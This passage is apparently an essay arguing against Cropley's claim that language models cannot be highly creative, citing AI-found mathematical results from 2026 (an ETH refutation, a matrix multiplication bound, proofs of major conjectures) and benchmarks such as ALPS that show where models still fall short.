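Majdoddin (2026) explains the main idea fairly clearly in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm counts the solutions to a 3-SAT problem by turning it into a calculation on a network in which every node connects to every other. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its connections. For each choice of all the strings, the computer multiplies the nodes' numbers together. Adding these products over every possible choice gives the answer.

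The sum is slow to compute because each node shares a string with every other node, so the computer can't handle any node separately. The algorithm gives each node its own copy of every string and adds a test that equals 1 if two copies agree and 0 if they don't. It then rewrites the tests.

A much simpler identity than the one in the paper shows why rewriting can help. If two bits *a* and *b* can each be 1 or −1, this expression tests whether they are equal:

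(1 + *ab*) / 2

The test gives 1 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. It links two nodes, but within each of its two terms the computer can work out the parts that depend on *a* and *b* separately. However, the number of terms doubles with every bit, which would cancel the benefit. Claude's algorithm replaces a block of tests with an exact sum of positive and negative terms. Each term is quick to compute because the computer can go through the network in whatever order suits that term.

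The algorithm then merges nodes into groups and repeats the process. Each level squares the number of nodes it can handle and divides the exponent by a constant, which is √2 in the version Majdoddin analyses. Ten levels divide the exponent by 32 but also raise the number of nodes from 4 to 4^1024.

The savings appear only for extremely large problems. Majdoddin calculates that, when a problem has as many clauses (guests, in the banquet) as variables, Anthropic's proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms only above 2^33,858 clauses. His own improvements lower this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider finds that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

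Both algorithms would score close to zero for effectiveness as banquet-planning software, but they are completely effective for their actual purpose, which was to settle a hypothesis. The standard definition of creativity has always made effectiveness depend on a purpose, which is another reason to doubt that anyone can calculate it from token probabilities alone.

Some ingredients of Anthropic's algorithm are old. The paper's references include three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the nineteenth century, and research on satisfiability and networks of tables. Majdoddin's small version of the construction uses the eight-square identity, which comes from the same algebra. People also found easier proofs once they knew that the hypothesis was false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs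 within days, and that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary. Existing mathematics seems to have been sufficient for the result, but specialists had not found it.

### Answers that specialists didn't expect

The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, or matrices, takes about *n*^3 steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and later researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many experts expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can have a lower one. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for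 the school method and 4 for an exponent of 2.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by the second step. Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas one example is enough to show that a faster method exists. Aaronson had not expected this to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. He had also often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. The result was very different from the "expected and unsurprising" responses that Cropley describes in the university's release.

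A surprising answer can come from an unoriginal method, so specialists' opinions of the methods are more useful here. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. Proofs in this area rely on codes, ways of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can catch errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" unlike the standard ones, and called it "some alien craziness".

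She meant this only partly as praise. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist. (Fortnow answers similar complaints in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) by pointing out that early versions of important human proofs were often messy too.) She also wrote within a day of the release, but she knew the existing codes well and didn't recognise this one, which is good evidence that the model did more than repeat a familiar method.

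The models fail far more often than they succeed. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems people gave it, and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution. However, these were major open problems that people had failed to solve for years. Success at this rate on such problems looks like the "occasional" success that Cropley grants only to skilled people.

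### How much people contributed

The best-known proof of the year is a weaker test of Cropley's claim because a mathematician helped find it. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

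Other work from the same autumn divided the labour differently.

| Work | What people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refutation of ETH | Helped to improve the presentation | Found the core algorithm |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Guided the approach | Moved ahead of Alpöge near the end |
| Mazor and Pass's simpler refutation of ETH | Supplied the main ideas | Explored definitions and approaches, and helped with formal details and writing |
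| Majdoddin's analysis of Anthropic's algorithm | Chose the questions and directions, and approved every statement | Searched the literature, developed proofs, wrote code and drafted the text |

Only the first row meets the condition that a model must do the creative part alone, and even there people supplied the question. Runco would say that this leaves out problem finding, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* quotes Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's view that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Impagliazzo and Paturi's hypothesis did shape a whole area of research. But mathematicians get full credit for settling other people's conjectures, as Andrew Wiles did for proving a theorem that Pierre de Fermat had stated more than 300 years earlier. Cropley also judges products, so who posed the question shouldn't affect the score.

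A checker can only pick out a proof that the model has already written, so it adds no ideas. This weakens another possible reply, that search and checking did the creative work and the language model only supplied raw material.

Cropley could also suggest that Anthropic's internal model has the "new architecture" he asks for, since the company hasn't published its design. But Anthropic measures the model's work in output tokens, so it still seems to produce text the way his calculation assumes. A more likely explanation is post-training that rewards proofs for passing a check.

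A better objection is that success may depend on having a way to check results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as researchers at Anthropic. They tried to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and a tendency to flatter users, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That is a direct comparison with professionals, but the agents could measure whether each idea had worked, which a novelist trying an unusual ending cannot do.

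### Combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* uses Boden's division of creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were previously inconceivable. Non-Euclidean geometry was transformational because it dropped an assumption about parallel lines that mathematicians had relied on for two thousand years.

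The paper, from April 2026, argues that AI agents can manage the first two kinds but not the third. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a search engine or a program it has written. Each action is a likely continuation of the text so far, so the agent stays within the patterns it has learned. This holds even when the agent writes its own tools, because the same model writes them. The argument resembles Cropley's, but the paper allows that a whole product can be creative even if every step towards it is standard. It also makes an exception for models that have moved away from human patterns through further training, which may include the systems that produced the autumn proofs.

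Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of mathematics. He observes that almost all of AI's discoveries up to August 2026 were examples of a kind that people had already specified, such as a better construction or a counterexample. He contrasts them with the work of Évariste Galois. Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but some of these equations can be solved that way, and no list of examples could explain which. Galois attached to each equation a group of rearrangements of its solutions, and the structure of the group gave the answer. The group was a new kind of object, and Gangloff thinks that a system limited to recombining and searching existing building blocks could never invent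 one. He accepts that it is an open question whether current systems are limited in this way.

Results since then have weakened part of his case. The lower bound for matrix multiplication covers every possible method, so no single example could prove it. The same is true of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, when the table is large. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture on 23 November.

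However, a proof of impossibility doesn't necessarily introduce a new kind of object. The strange code in the Unique Games proof may be one, but groups became important because later mathematicians used them throughout mathematics, and nobody can yet tell whether that will happen with the code.

The refutation of ETH looks more like combination and exploration. It overturned a widely held belief but left most of the field's concepts and methods in place. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that computer scientists can keep many of the results that relied on ETH by switching to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. ETH ruled out any algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The 1990 hypothesis rules out only exponents such as *n*^0.99 or *n*^0.999, which are smaller than the new algorithm's for large enough *n*.

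In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he still believes P versus NP will need new techniques that AI won't find by itself, but that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought AI that could fill in the details of his own proofs was a long way off, but less than five years later AI was finding the proofs.

Even if he is right, the limit would be far above the one Cropley proposes. Gasarch guesses that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that people already know. Most professional mathematicians spend their careers combining and extending existing ideas, and very few do work comparable to Galois's. An AI that could never transform a field might still do excellent professional work.

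### Where models still fall short

Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *ALPS*, directly test whether a model can invent a mathematical object. They give it a law for combining pairs of elements, similar to the law *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for adding numbers. The model must either prove that the law holds only in a set with one element or construct an infinite set with an operation that obeys it. A program has already proved that no finite set with two or more elements can satisfy the law, so the model can't find the answer by trying small cases.

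Infinite sets can obey such laws because they behave in ways that finite sets can't. For example, if you add 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the results are all different, but none of them is 0. In a finite set, a rule that gives every element a different result has to use up all the elements. Xie and colleagues can generate new laws without limit, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Software checks every solution.

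The best model tested solved 14% of the problems that called for a proof and none of those that called for a construction. This fits the view that models are better at deduction than at inventing structures. But the problems are hard for other methods too. Eight configurations of leading theorem-proving programs solved only 2.2% of the 4,141 laws in the main set, and 20 times as much computing added 0.6%. The test is therefore too difficult to show where professional ability begins, though it can expose a weakness.

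*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on more ordinary research. Each model made 100 successive attempts to improve a program that trains a small language model, and the system kept only the changes that helped. Between 22% and 28% of the changes helped. Most were new in their details, but only 22% to 48% altered a setting or combination of settings that the model hadn't tried before. GPT-5.5 once adjusted the same settings 13 times in a row, and DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to an earlier direction 60 times.

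Attempts that used new settings made up 37% of the total but produced 62.8% of the improvement. On average, they produced nearly three times as much improvement as the other attempts, even counting the failures. A strict trade-off between novelty and effectiveness would predict the opposite. Timing may explain some of the difference, because models tend to try new settings early in a run, when large improvements are easier to find. The models that explored more widely also tended to get better results, but with only six models this could be chance (*p* = 0.063).

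The research group Epoch AI found similar habits in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

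That last weakness matters most for creative work without an automatic check, where a model with poor judgment may discard its own best attempt.

### Which of Cropley's claims survive

Finding Anthropic's algorithm was expert work, and the model did it without human input. That refutes the claim that a language model "will always produce something average". It also refutes the limit in Cropley's abstract, if that limit applies to everything a model can write. The release's claim that models will never rival the most creative people looks wrong for solving mathematical problems, but remains open for posing them or founding new fields.

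Cropley's suggestion that models need ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns" is more plausible, but he was wrong to assume that only a new architecture could supply them. Training that rewards correct results may be enough.

Cropley's doubts that AI can match playwrights, songwriters and artists also still stand, because a proof is little evidence of whether a model can write a great play. ALPS and Epoch AI's results give some reason to share those doubts, but they suggest weaknesses in inventing structures and judging finished work, which his calculation doesn't include.
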